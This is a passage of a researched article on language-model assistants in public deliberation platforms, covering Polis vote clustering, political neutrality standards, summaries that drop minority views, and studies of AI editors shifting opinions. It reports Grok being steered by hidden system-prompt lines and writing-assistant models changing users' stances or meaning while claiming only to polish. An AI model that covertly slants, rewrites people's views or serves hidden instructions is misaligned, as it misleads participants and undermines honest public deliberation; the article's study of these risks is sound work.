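# Language model assistants in deliberation platforms: hidden bias, dark patterns, opinion steering and the safeguards proposed

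## Deliberation platforms and the work language models do in them

A deliberation platform is software in which people exchange statements or arguments on a shared question and vote on or rank them. Towns use these platforms to ask residents what to build or fix, and Taiwan used one when it worked out rules for Uber. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) places them between a survey and a focus group, because people answer in their own words, but thousands can take part at once and the organisers can count the results. Polis, Remesh and Make.org are well-known examples.

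Many deliberation platforms now include a language model (below, a model), a system that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies, edits and summaries. The feature a platform builds on the model is its assistant. Participants deliberate on the platform, the operator (often a city or a non-profit) runs it, and the provider is the company that trained the model. Participants can read what the assistant writes but can rarely read the instructions it was given, and most worries about these assistants stem from this.

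### How Polis sorts people by their votes

Polis is open-source software that dates from 2012. According to *Polis*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains the software, participants submit statements of under 140 characters. The software sends these semi-randomly to other participants, who click agree, disagree or pass instead of replying.

Suppose four residents vote on three statements. Polis records an agree as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0.

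| | Build more bike lanes | Cut the property tax | Retime the traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Ben | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Cara | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dev | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Polis turns each person's row into a point on a two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, a standard method for reducing many columns of data to a few while keeping as much of the variation as possible. People who vote alike land close together. The software then tries sorting people into two to five groups and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated clusters. In this example, Ana, Ben and Cara form one group and Dev is alone in the other.

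Now compare the bike lanes with the traffic lights. Each got three agrees out of four, so a plain tally would call it a draw. Polis instead estimates, for each group, the chance that a member agrees, as (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2), and multiplies the groups' figures together. The bike lanes get 4/5 × 1/3, or about 0.27. The traffic lights get 3/5 × 2/3, or 0.40, and come out ahead, because they have support in both groups and the bike lanes have none in Dev's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, call this score group-aware consensus and present it as a protection against the tyranny of the majority. (A real conversation would leave all four residents off the map, since Polis drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements. And where a participant never saw a statement, Polis fills the gap with the average vote on it.)

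None of this uses a language model, and anyone with the voting data can repeat the calculations, but the operator can still bias the conversation. The operator writes the opening question and usually supplies the first "seed" statements, which carry weight because around 90% of participants only vote. The operator can also approve or reject each new statement (Computational Democracy Project, *Moderation*). Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) report in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* that they have seen moderators remove perfectly reasonable statements that challenged the framing of the question.

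### The jobs that models take on

Language models appeal to platform operators mainly because they save labour. According to Goldberg and colleagues, making full sense of one large conversation takes dozens of hours from someone who knows statistics and can write. Few town halls employ such a person. Once operators have a model to write summaries, they find other uses for it.

| Job | What participants see | What normally stays hidden |
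|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | A reply in a chat window | The standing instructions, the source passages, whatever the reply left out |
| Drafting and polishing contributions | The author sees a suggested wording; everyone else sees only the finished statement | The author's original words, and the model's part in changing them |
| Moderating | The statements that got through | The statements held back, and the score or rule that stopped them |
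| Summarising | A report with themes and points of agreement | Which statements fed each sentence, and which dropped out |
| Proposing common ground | A statement to vote on | The instruction behind it and the drafts that lost |
| Predicting or casting votes | A tally or an opinion map | Which votes came from people and which from the model |

Some of these uses are fairly well established. Democracy Technologies, an outlet that covers participation software, reports that screening for abusive language is widespread and that a human administrator typically makes the final decision on flagged text. It also describes Panoramic, a chatbot from Make.org that answers questions about a French citizens' assembly and links to the relevant recordings and documents. Drafting statements of common ground is a newer use. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind model that writes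 group statements from individual opinions.

The risk depends on when the model is used. If it runs only after voting has closed, it can distort the report, but sceptics can still check the report against the original votes. If it answers questions or words the statements while people are still making up their minds, it can change the votes themselves, leaving no unaffected record to check against.

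Even a harmless rewrite involves choices. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes iDem, a European project that simplifies official prose for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. One source sentence gave life expectancy at birth in Scotland as 76.8 years for males and 81.0 for females. In the simplified version, babies "were expected to live 77 years if they were boys" and 81 if they were girls. This is far easier to read, but it rounds 76.8 to 77 without telling the reader. The difference is trivial here, but a similar change by a model summarising a disputed tax plan might matter a great deal to readers.

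### What shapes an answer, and who controls it

When a resident asks a town's assistant whether a planned bypass would cut traffic, much of how it answers was determined long before the question.

The provider trains the model by having it repeatedly predict the next word in an enormous body of text and adjusting it until the predictions are good. Sharoff puts the training text for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, at around 500 billion words. A model's writing about bypasses therefore tends to reflect what people have most often written about them.

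A model that has only been pretrained can continue text, but it does not reliably answer questions or stay civil. Providers therefore add post-training, which shapes how the model behaves and what it tends to favour. In a common method, people judge the model's outputs, and the model is then adjusted towards the ones they preferred. Providers also add guardrails against output such as racist or sexually explicit text. Post-training makes a model much more usable, but it can also introduce the tastes of the judges or the provider.

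The operator's turn comes later. It chooses the model and writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that go to the model along with every question and that participants normally do not see. The system prompt might ask for short answers in plain English. It might also ask the model to mention the council's preferred route first. (The provider can add standing instructions of its own.)

Many assistants also use retrieval. When a resident asks a question, the platform searches a fixed set of documents, such as the council's traffic studies, and gives the model the best-matching passages to answer from. The operator usually chooses the documents. Sharoff points out that the model can still override the passages with what it learned in training.

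The model receives the instructions, the passages and the question together and then writes its answer. The resident controls only the question. If the answer leans towards the bypass, the resident has no good way to tell whether the lean came from the training text, the post-training, a line in the system prompt or a one-sided set of documents. The operator can reread its own instructions, but it usually can't see how the provider trained the model.

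### The 2023 pilots with Claude

The 2023 paper by Small and colleagues is an early attempt to set out what language models could do for Polis and what could go wrong. Six of its nine authors belonged to the Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, and three to Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, so they were testing their own organizations' products. They mostly used a 2018 conversation in which about 2,000 of the 65,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, discussed what should change in the area.

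Sorting the statements into topics went well, and the researchers saw little danger in it. The first summaries agreed with their own reading of the data but could be hard to use. For example, one described a group that "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis" but left out what the comments said. A later version of Claude, which could take in the whole conversation at once, wrote fuller and clearer summaries. It also added political labels, calling one group progressive and the other conservative, although the input had identified them only by number.

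To find common ground, the pilot used Claude to write new statements "likely to get consensus". The prompt contained only an earlier summary by Claude, with none of the original statements or votes, so any mistake in the summary would have carried over into the new statements. The results were bland. One read, in part, "we all want a safe, supportive and thriving community", which few people would probably disagree with and which gives a mayor little to act on. No residents voted on these statements, so the pilot cannot show whether they would have won support.

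Vote prediction gave the most striking result. In a large conversation, more than 90% of the possible votes can be missing because most people see only a small share of the statements, so good predictions of the missing votes would be useful. A language model without post-training was given up to 30 of a participant's earlier votes and asked to predict the next. Its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that when it gave a 90% chance of an agree vote, people agreed about 90% of the time. It was at least 90% confident in most cases.

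Claude also voted on the statements itself. Its votes were closer to those of the more socially progressive group, and it passed less often than that group did, even though it has no experience of living in Bowling Green.

The paper discusses the risks of each job separately. Summaries can contain invented details or a political lean, and the paper proposes showing them to the participants for correction. Help with wording could erode people's own ways of speaking and nudge them towards "an artificial consensus". In the paper's view, the safest help is to suggest splitting a statement that contains two ideas.

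Statements written by a model raised a harder problem. The paper said that participants should know about them, and providers' terms of service required disclosure, but a label would probably change how people vote and so spoil the measurement. The paper suggested two compromises. The platform could announce that some statements came from a model and identify them only at the end, or reveal each statement's source right after people vote on it. Either way, people learn which statements came from a model only after voting, which is uncomfortable in a process that depends on their trust.

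Small and colleagues rejected replacing participants with simulations "on both ethical and performance grounds", though models that predict votes this well may tempt operators to do it. They wrote that it would be catastrophic for large-scale deliberation if whole groups were replaced by imitations designed by a very different population. They argued that the predictions could be systematically wrong for people who hold unusual combinations of opinions. Their other objection would hold even if the predictions were perfect, because simulations don't help people understand each other or find new leaders, as deliberation does. They did accept simulated conversations for testing software or training facilitators.

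These models date from the first half of 2023, so their clumsier sentences are weak evidence about current systems. The argument over replacement has, if anything, become more pressing, because better prediction makes replacement more tempting.

### What platforms do now

Bowling Green used Polis again in 2025 to ask residents what they wanted over the next 25 years. In 33 days, nearly 8,000 people, about a tenth of the residents, cast more than a million votes, PBS reported. Tech Brew (2025) put the number of written responses at nearly 4,000. According to Apolitical, a model processed the responses only after the conversation had closed. The tool was Sensemaker, which was developed by Google's Jigsaw unit and runs on Gemini. Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* lists three functions: identifying topics, sorting statements into them, and summarising the statements and voting patterns.

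Later that year, Jigsaw had participants talk with a chatbot (Albergotti, 2025, *Jigsaw CEO Yasmin Green on the power of AI in polling*) in We the People, its project with the Napolitan Institute. The project recruited five people from every US congressional district, more than 2,400 in all (Napolitan Institute, 2025). Participants also voted on propositions that AI had generated from everyone's conversations (Jigsaw, *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*).

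Some projects also simulate respondents. Albergotti contrasts Jigsaw's approach with that of Aaru, a company that uses AI personalities instead of humans in political polls. Agora, a project at the MIT Media Lab, falls between the two. An AI interviewer spoke with ninety American workers about the minimum wage, and a model now predicts how each of them would respond to any policy a user types in. The lab puts the accuracy at 85%. Each prediction comes with a clip of the worker's voice, so users can hear the person whose response is being predicted, though that worker never voted on the policy.

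Much of the recent writing accepts models in a supporting role. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that models should help citizens find information, express themselves and understand each other, but should be kept at a distance from formal decisions. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, worries more about the public bodies that buy the tools than about the tools themselves. These bodies often lack the staff to evaluate a vendor's system, and they routinely waive their audit rights or use them poorly. No established international standard or certification exists for AI in deliberation. Weinberg writes that when a model condenses thousands of contributions into a few pages, neither participants nor organisers have an accessible way to check its work.

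## Hidden bias in answers and summaries

An assistant has a slant when it consistently favors one side of a contested question. The slant is a hidden bias when nobody has told the participants about it.

A slant consistently favours one side, so its effects add up over many conversations, while random errors roughly cancel out. For example, a random error in a traffic figure may favour a planned bypass in one resident's conversation, and another error may favour the other side in the next. Telling a slant from random error requires asking the same question many times. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, put 239 policy statements to several models, using 72 wordings of each statement and drawing 30 answers to every wording. They turned the answers into a score from −1 to 1. A model that opposes a policy however the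 question is phrased scores close to −1, and one that wavers scores close to 0.

Open advocacy isn't hidden bias. If a campaign group runs an assistant that argues for the bypass and puts its name at the top of the page, users know what they are getting. A one-sided reply isn't hidden bias either when a resident has asked for the strongest case against the bypass, but the same reply would be a problem if the resident had asked an open question. The definition doesn't depend on intent, and an operator may not know that its own assistant is slanted.

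### A standard for neutral answers

Calling an answer slanted requires some idea of a neutral one. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes a measurable baseline in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), after rejecting two simpler ones.

Requiring an assistant to state only true facts does not prevent hidden bias, because a careful choice of true facts can still mislead. A rule that it should never change anyone's mind would also fail. A developer could train a model this way by penalising every shift in opinion, but the model would then have to hide or argue against any fact that might change people's opinions. If a study finds that a proposed bypass would send lorries past a school, residents ought to be able to learn this and change their minds.

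Stray's own standard is maximum equal approval. An answer meets it if as many people as possible on each side would agree that it fairly includes their view, and if the same percentage agrees on each side. Here is how it would work with invented figures for the bypass:

| Answer | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the bypass | 85% | 35% |
| Declines to discuss it | 40% | 40% |
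| Gives each side's best arguments | 70% | 68% |

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turn the standard into a two-step rule. The first step discards an answer if another has higher approval on one side and no lower approval on the other. This removes the refusal, which both sides approve of equally, but less than they approve of the third answer. (Economists call the remaining answers the Pareto frontier.) The second step picks the remaining answer with the smallest gap in approval, |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval. The gap is 50 points for the first answer and 2 for the third, so the rule picks the third.

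They then tested the rule on 20 divisive American issues, including abortion and gun control. They took 200 questions from Reddit, some neutral and some angry, and collected eight answers to each. Five were the default answers of five models. GPT wrote the other three, one arguing for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph from each side. The 7,434 participants stated their position on an issue and then rated an answer without knowing which model had written it. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

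| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Four of the five defaults pleased liberals more than conservatives. Grok's default pleased both sides about equally, but it reached the frontier on just one issue in 20 because other answers usually pleased both sides more. The balanced answer was the most neutral on 60% of the issues. On average, each side's approval of it was less than 10 points lower than for an answer that simply took their side, though among conservatives on abortion the difference was 26 points. Some people object to any mention of the other side, such as the participant who wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

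The lean is liberal overall but varies a good deal by issue. On school vouchers and hate speech, most of the defaults did better with conservatives. A town therefore can't infer much from a model's general politics about how an assistant will treat its bypass.

Maximum equal approval can miss some omissions, which matters for platforms. People will probably notice if an answer leaves out their own side's favourite argument, but they can't object to the absence of a fact they have never heard of. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that true political neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, and that developers can only approximate it. Stray's rule is best read as one such approximation, with the advantage that an operator can run the survey.

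### When one side has the facts wrong

Stray and colleagues deliberately tested questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Suppose instead that a town closes its high street to cars for a year. Accidents fall from 12 to 5, but many opponents of the closure believe that they rose. The assistant could answer a question about safety in three ways (the figures are again invented):

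| Answer | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents |
|---|---|---|
| A: gives the accident figures and stops | 90% | 30% |
| B: reports that residents disagree about whether accidents rose | 55% | 55% |
| C: gives the figures, then the opponents' case about deliveries and disabled parking | 80% | 60% |

If A and B are the only candidates, the rule picks B, the answer that treats a settled matter as open. If C is added, B drops out because both sides prefer C to B, and C wins because it has a smaller gap than A. But if only 50% of opponents approved of C, B would survive the first step and win with a gap of zero. The rule therefore picks a true answer only if enough of the people who are wrong will accept being corrected by an answer that otherwise treats them fairly.

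Stray and colleagues expect that they often will, arguing that people object to misleading arguments from the other side, which lowers approval for answers like B, and that most factual disputes are really about which sources to trust. This seems plausible for many local disputes, but they describe it as a question for future work, and their experiment can't settle it. *Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025), an earlier plan for the project, lists telling the truth as a separate goal. An operator would do well to keep it separate by first removing answers that contradict the record and then applying maximum equal approval to the rest. In the example, this removes B, and C wins with either figure.

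In some questions, fact, law and values are hard to separate. Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* (2025) describes how Stray compared three kinds of answer to the question of whether the war in Gaza is a genocide: a firm verdict, a vague reply about complexity, and an answer that gives both sides' arguments. By Stray's standard, the last is best.

It is also unclear who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest that if an answer has room for k positions and the population is n, any like-minded group of at least n/k people should be entitled to representation. In a town of 900 with room for three positions, a group would need 300 people. Whoever runs the assistant would then no longer decide which views are "fringe". But 300 people who share a false belief would qualify, and a group of 100 with a good point would have no guarantee of being represented. Organised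 groups would also have a reason to inflate their numbers.

### Where a slant comes from

The remedy for a slant depends on whether it comes from the model's training, the system prompt or the assistant's sources.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training contributes most to political bias. Ceron and colleagues sampled the training text of three open models and found 1.7 to 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Only about 5% of the documents in the initial training text leaned either way. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the text correlated strongly with the positions of the models (r = 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Most of the models already showed this correlation before post-training.

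In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared seven small open models before and after post-training, using scenarios in which, for example, one country shoots down another's military aircraft. Each model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably, and the researchers swapped the countries' roles to cancel out order effects. Six of the seven models were close to neutral before post-training. Afterwards, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1, and it was the only model that ended up clearly pro-China. Post-training moved six of the seven models in the direction expected from their makers' home countries, but with so few models this could be chance.

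Both results could be right. One concerns domestic policy and the other rivalry between countries, and Bladon and Bent concede that the earlier versions may have held leanings that their test didn't bring out. Ceron and colleagues, for their part, found a correlation, which can't show that the text caused the models' positions. An operator can't correct either stage in any case. It can test the model on its own local questions and choose a different one. A bilingual town should test in both languages, since the French model Mistral disfavoured France when Bladon and Bent asked in English and mildly favoured it in French. (The English figure is shaky, because the model put only 9% of its probability on the permitted answers.)

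A system prompt is much easier to change. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, under the various system prompts that xAI had used over time. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). New instructions can evidently shift a model's answers a long way, though not always in the direction their writer wants.

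The choice of sources can produce a slant even when the assistant reports every source accurately. If a council loads three studies by its own roads department and nothing from the residents' association, a faithful answer will lean towards the department's view. Instructions can also control the choice of sources. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore all sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. That July, a newer version of Grok was looking up Musk's views before answering, and xAI changed the system prompt to stop it (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, 2025).

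### Grok and South Africa, May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to its replies on the social network X, whatever the question. When one user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then brought up the supposed persecution of white South Africans, according to AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025).

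xAI posted an explanation, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprinted in full. At about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt of the Grok bot on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had got around the company's review process.

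The technical part of this account is believable. The remarks started suddenly, stuck to one topic regardless of the question, and were gone by the next day. A line in the system prompt would produce that pattern, whereas retraining a model and then undoing the training within a day would be a strange way to produce it. Grok's own replies also attributed the remarks to its instructions, but *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* points out that language models readily invent explanations of their own behaviour, so the replies are poor evidence.

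xAI's statement is the only evidence that the change was unauthorised. The company didn't name the person who made it, publish the altered text or explain how it got past review. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) also relied on the company's post. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when a cofounder said that an employee had added the line about Musk and Trump without asking anyone. Two such episodes in three months make weak internal controls quite credible, but they don't show who wanted the May change.

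xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on. This didn't work as well as it sounds. In July the company blamed a run of antisemitic replies partly on a line encouraging Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and the programmer Simon Willison found that the line was missing from the published history. Published prompts help only if they are the ones actually in use.

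As of November 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their leading models, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Anthropic published the system prompts for its own chat product, but these don't apply to the interface that other organisations use to build on its models. A deliberation platform that uses this interface has its own system prompt, which the public will see only if the operator publishes it.

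People caught the Grok change because it was absurd. If a town's assistant were instructed to mention the council's preferred route first, every reply would still be on topic and sound reasonable. Stray's project plan warns of this kind of case, where the next change is subtler and nobody detects the bias.

### What summaries leave out

Summaries allow a slant that is harder still to catch, because it doesn't require a single misleading sentence. Suppose 200 residents comment on the bypass. Of these, 150 want it because it would take lorries out of the centre, and 30 worry about the cost. The other 20 live in a hamlet where the new road would cut the footpath to the school. A model writes:

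> Most residents support the bypass and expect quieter, safer streets. Some are concerned about the cost.

Both sentences are true, and anyone who checks them against the comments will find plenty of support. But neither mentions the objection about the footpath, which may be the only one the council could have met cheaply, by building a footbridge.

The points that recur most often tend to fill a short summary, so rarer ones can be left out. The usual check misses these omissions because it looks for comments that support each sentence in the summary. To find them, one has to check whether each comment is reflected in the summary. Links from the summary back to the comments have the same limit, since a missing point has no sentence to link from. An average score can also hide the problem. If a summary of 200 comments covered 180 perfectly and 20 not at all, it would still score 90%. *Faithful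 Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier work that similarly warns that systems can suppress minority views while producing summaries with much the same overall meaning.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a dataset for checking how well summaries represent individual comments. The researchers asked ten questions, five with two clear sides (such as whether tariffs would help or harm the United States) and five open-ended (such as how AI had changed people's lives). For each question, 300 Americans wrote an opinion, making 3,000 opinions in all. Five models then produced 750 summaries from samples of these opinions.

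Next, 4,500 other people judged the summaries, six to each. Each person first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative and how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary on the same four points.

The researchers used most of these judgements to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. On judgements held back from training, its scores correlated with people's at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. It was clearly a better substitute for human judges, but still a rough one.

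The researchers used DeliberationJudge to score summaries by 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores ranged from 0.55 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.62 for GPT-5 Mini. Summaries improved as the models received more opinions, but only up to about 100. This is a drawback for platforms that want to use models because they have thousands of contributions to summarize.

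To study minority views, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, tariffs and AI in daily life, and asked the writers whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented the writers who thought their opinion differed less well than the other writers. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

The researchers also identified minorities without asking anyone, using software to find opinions unlike others on the same side or topic. One person, for instance, thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. These opinions also scored lower, by about 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The two methods mostly found different people, with an overlap below 10%. Across all ten questions, the gap averaged 0.036 for unusual opinions and 0.001 for randomly chosen groups of the same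 size, so group size alone can't explain the lower scores.

The gap of 0.08 is about as large as the difference between the best and worst of the 18 models, so switching to a better model would not obviously solve the problem. The size of the gap is uncertain, though. The scores come from DeliberationJudge, which may be worse at recognising unusual opinions in a summary. Some people who saw themselves as a minority had also written little more than that they weren't sure, which is hard for any summary to represent. The models favoured whichever opinions were common, and these could be left-wing or right-wing depending on the platform.

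The order of the opinions doesn't seem to consistently affect how well a summary represents them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested whether models favor comments in certain positions, such as the top of a long list. It plotted how well summaries by GPT-5 Mini and a mid-sized Qwen model represented opinions at each position in lists of 500 and 1,000, and found no consistent rise or fall. The paper's list of contributions and an abstract on a Stanford website still name input order as a source of bias, but the detailed results don't support this. The test covered only two models and two questions, but an operator could easily repeat it by shuffling the comments and running the summary again.

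Operators can also choose which opinions the model summarises. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) describes a method that selects a smaller set of opinions with the same spread as the full set and has the model summarise only those. The resulting summaries reflected the range of opinion better and put less emphasis on the majority. For the bypass, though, one comment in ten in the smaller set would still be about the footpath, as in the full set, so operators would still have to instruct the model to include it.

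Summaries written by people are not necessarily fairer. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) compared short statements by a model with the official press releases of six Swiss parties on twelve legislative projects. The model's statements, limited to 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), generally covered more of the range of opinion inside each party, although the advantage varied across the political spectrum. However, the judges were simulated lawmakers built from legislative records. Press releases are also a weak comparison, because parties write them to look united. A summary by a town clerk trying to be fair would be a better one.

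## How slanted edits can shift the opinion of a whole group

A slanted answer reaches only the resident who asked. But if an assistant edits people's contributions, its slant ends up in statements that other participants read as their neighbours' views. Those readers may change their opinions slightly, then write their own statements and have the assistant edit those too.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) measures how language models change the opinions in texts they edit, works out what would happen if a whole network used the same editor, and audits a feature on X that explains posts to readers.

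### What editing does to an opinion

The researchers gave nine models human-written texts on 13 contested topics, such as gun control and nuclear energy. Some were old posts from X to improve, and the rest were one-sentence arguments to turn into posts. The system prompt asked for clear and concise posts "while keeping the user's voice and meaning".

To score the opinions, the researchers used embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. For each topic, they averaged the lists for texts already labelled as in favour and, separately, for those labelled as against. A new text then got a score between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), depending on which average it was closer to. They combined five such scorers, which together put 90% of the arguments and 87% of the posts on the correct side. They measured the bias of an edit as the text's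 score after the edit minus its score before.

Different models tended to push in the same direction. According to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026), they favoured gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and pushed against atheism and the death penalty. The main analysis covered only texts that stayed on the same side after editing, but the researchers also counted those that switched sides. The table shows how often texts switched with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

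| Topic | Gemma: against → in favour | Gemma: in favour → against | Luna: against → in favour | Luna: in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Marijuana legalisation | 26.0% | 1.3% | 14.8% | 1.2% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

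Luna switched the stance of fewer texts than Gemma did on most topics and didn't show Gemma's lean against atheism, but it still turned a fifth of the texts opposing gun control into texts supporting it.

Some of these switches must be scoring errors, particularly on feminism, where the scorers were right only 82% of the time. But all nine models edited the same texts, so scoring errors on the originals can't explain why the share of anti-feminist texts that switched ranged from 17% to 61% across models.

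The published examples are also hard to attribute to scoring. One post called abortion murder, and Llama 3.1 8B returned it with #ProChoice. Another asked whether the country was desperate enough to consider "a 60+ woman as president". Alibaba's Qwen3 32B rewrote this to ask whether people were ready "to embrace the power of experience". In other cases the model seems to have missed a joke, as when a sarcastic post about melting ice, tagged #climatechangehoax, came back as a sincere one tagged #ClimateAction.

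The smaller shifts are harder to interpret because the score measures how confident the scorers are about which side a text is on. A wry post tagged #feminist went from 0.70 to 0.97 when Llama rewrote it as a proud declaration, but its author may have been just as feminist before the edit and only less obvious about it.

A model's stated opinions only partly predict the bias in its edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues had each model complete a statement of belief on each topic and scored the result. The correlation between these scores and the bias of the model's edits was 0.41, so stated opinions account for only about a sixth of the variation in bias (0.41² ≈ 0.17). A model that gives a balanced answer about the bypass could still tilt residents' statements about it, and an operator can only find out by comparing statements before and after editing.

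The researchers also added one sentence to the start of Gemma's system prompt, ranging from "You strongly support conservative views" to the liberal equivalent. The edits shifted to match, most clearly for posts about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. An operator could therefore slant edits by adding a single line that participants never see.

### What readers and writers make of the edits

No people judged the edited texts in that experiment. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) provide much of the missing evidence in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a second version from the writer's paragraph, their bullet points or only their rating of the proposal. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but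 they changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that a model had been involved. On scales from 0 to 100, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident with the model's help. Distortions across all the scales were about half as large when the model was given the writer's full paragraph as when it was given only a rating or bullet points.

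In a follow-up, the researchers added 113 words to the prompt telling the model not to distort the writer's stance, but this didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration. Generating several versions and using a purpose-trained model to pick the most faithful one cut it by 55%, but writers then preferred the assisted text in 49% of cases, down from 59%. Writers liked sounding clear and confident, and readers tend to see people who sound that way as more extreme.

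This exaggeration differs from the slant that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured. If an assistant makes supporters of the bypass sound keener and opponents sound angrier, the two changes may cancel out in the average. The edits have to favour one side to move the whole group.

Restricting an assistant to grammar corrections does not reliably stop it from changing a writer's meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested this restriction on 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is nearly the opposite. Across the essays, even grammar edits significantly changed the meaning, and edits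 by three companies' models moved the essays in a common direction. The students' own revisions were smaller and more varied.

Tsirtsis and colleagues gave LinkedIn's tool for polishing posts as one of their main real-world examples. In July 2026, LinkedIn replaced it with a proofreader intended to leave the user's voice alone (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*). That is probably an improvement, but the grammar results suggest that a platform should test a proofreader too.

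### From one edit to a whole group

To see what small biases might add up to, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a mathematical description of how people influence each other's opinions. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, write that experiments have validated it for small and medium-sized groups. Each person starts with an innate opinion between 0 and 1, and in every round mixes it with the opinions of their neighbours in the network:

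new opinion = λ × innate opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' opinions

The weight λ is the person's stubbornness. Someone with λ = 1 never moves, and someone with λ = 0 simply adopts the average. (The average can be weighted, so that some neighbours count for more.)

Tsirtsis and colleagues added an editor between the neighbours. An opinion x reaches other people as

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν is the point that the editor treats as neutral and m is the share of the original opinion that survives. A text already at ν comes through unchanged, and every other text moves towards it.

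Suppose residents are discussing the bypass, with 0 meaning firmly against and 1 firmly in favour. Everyone starts at 0.5 and has λ = 0.2. With m = 0.9 and ν = 0.7, the editor turns a statement at 0.5 into one at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52, a change of 0.02 that few people would notice.

After reading each other's edited statements, the residents move to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.516. In the next round they write from 0.516, and the editor pushes the new statements up again, to about 0.534. The process continues like this:

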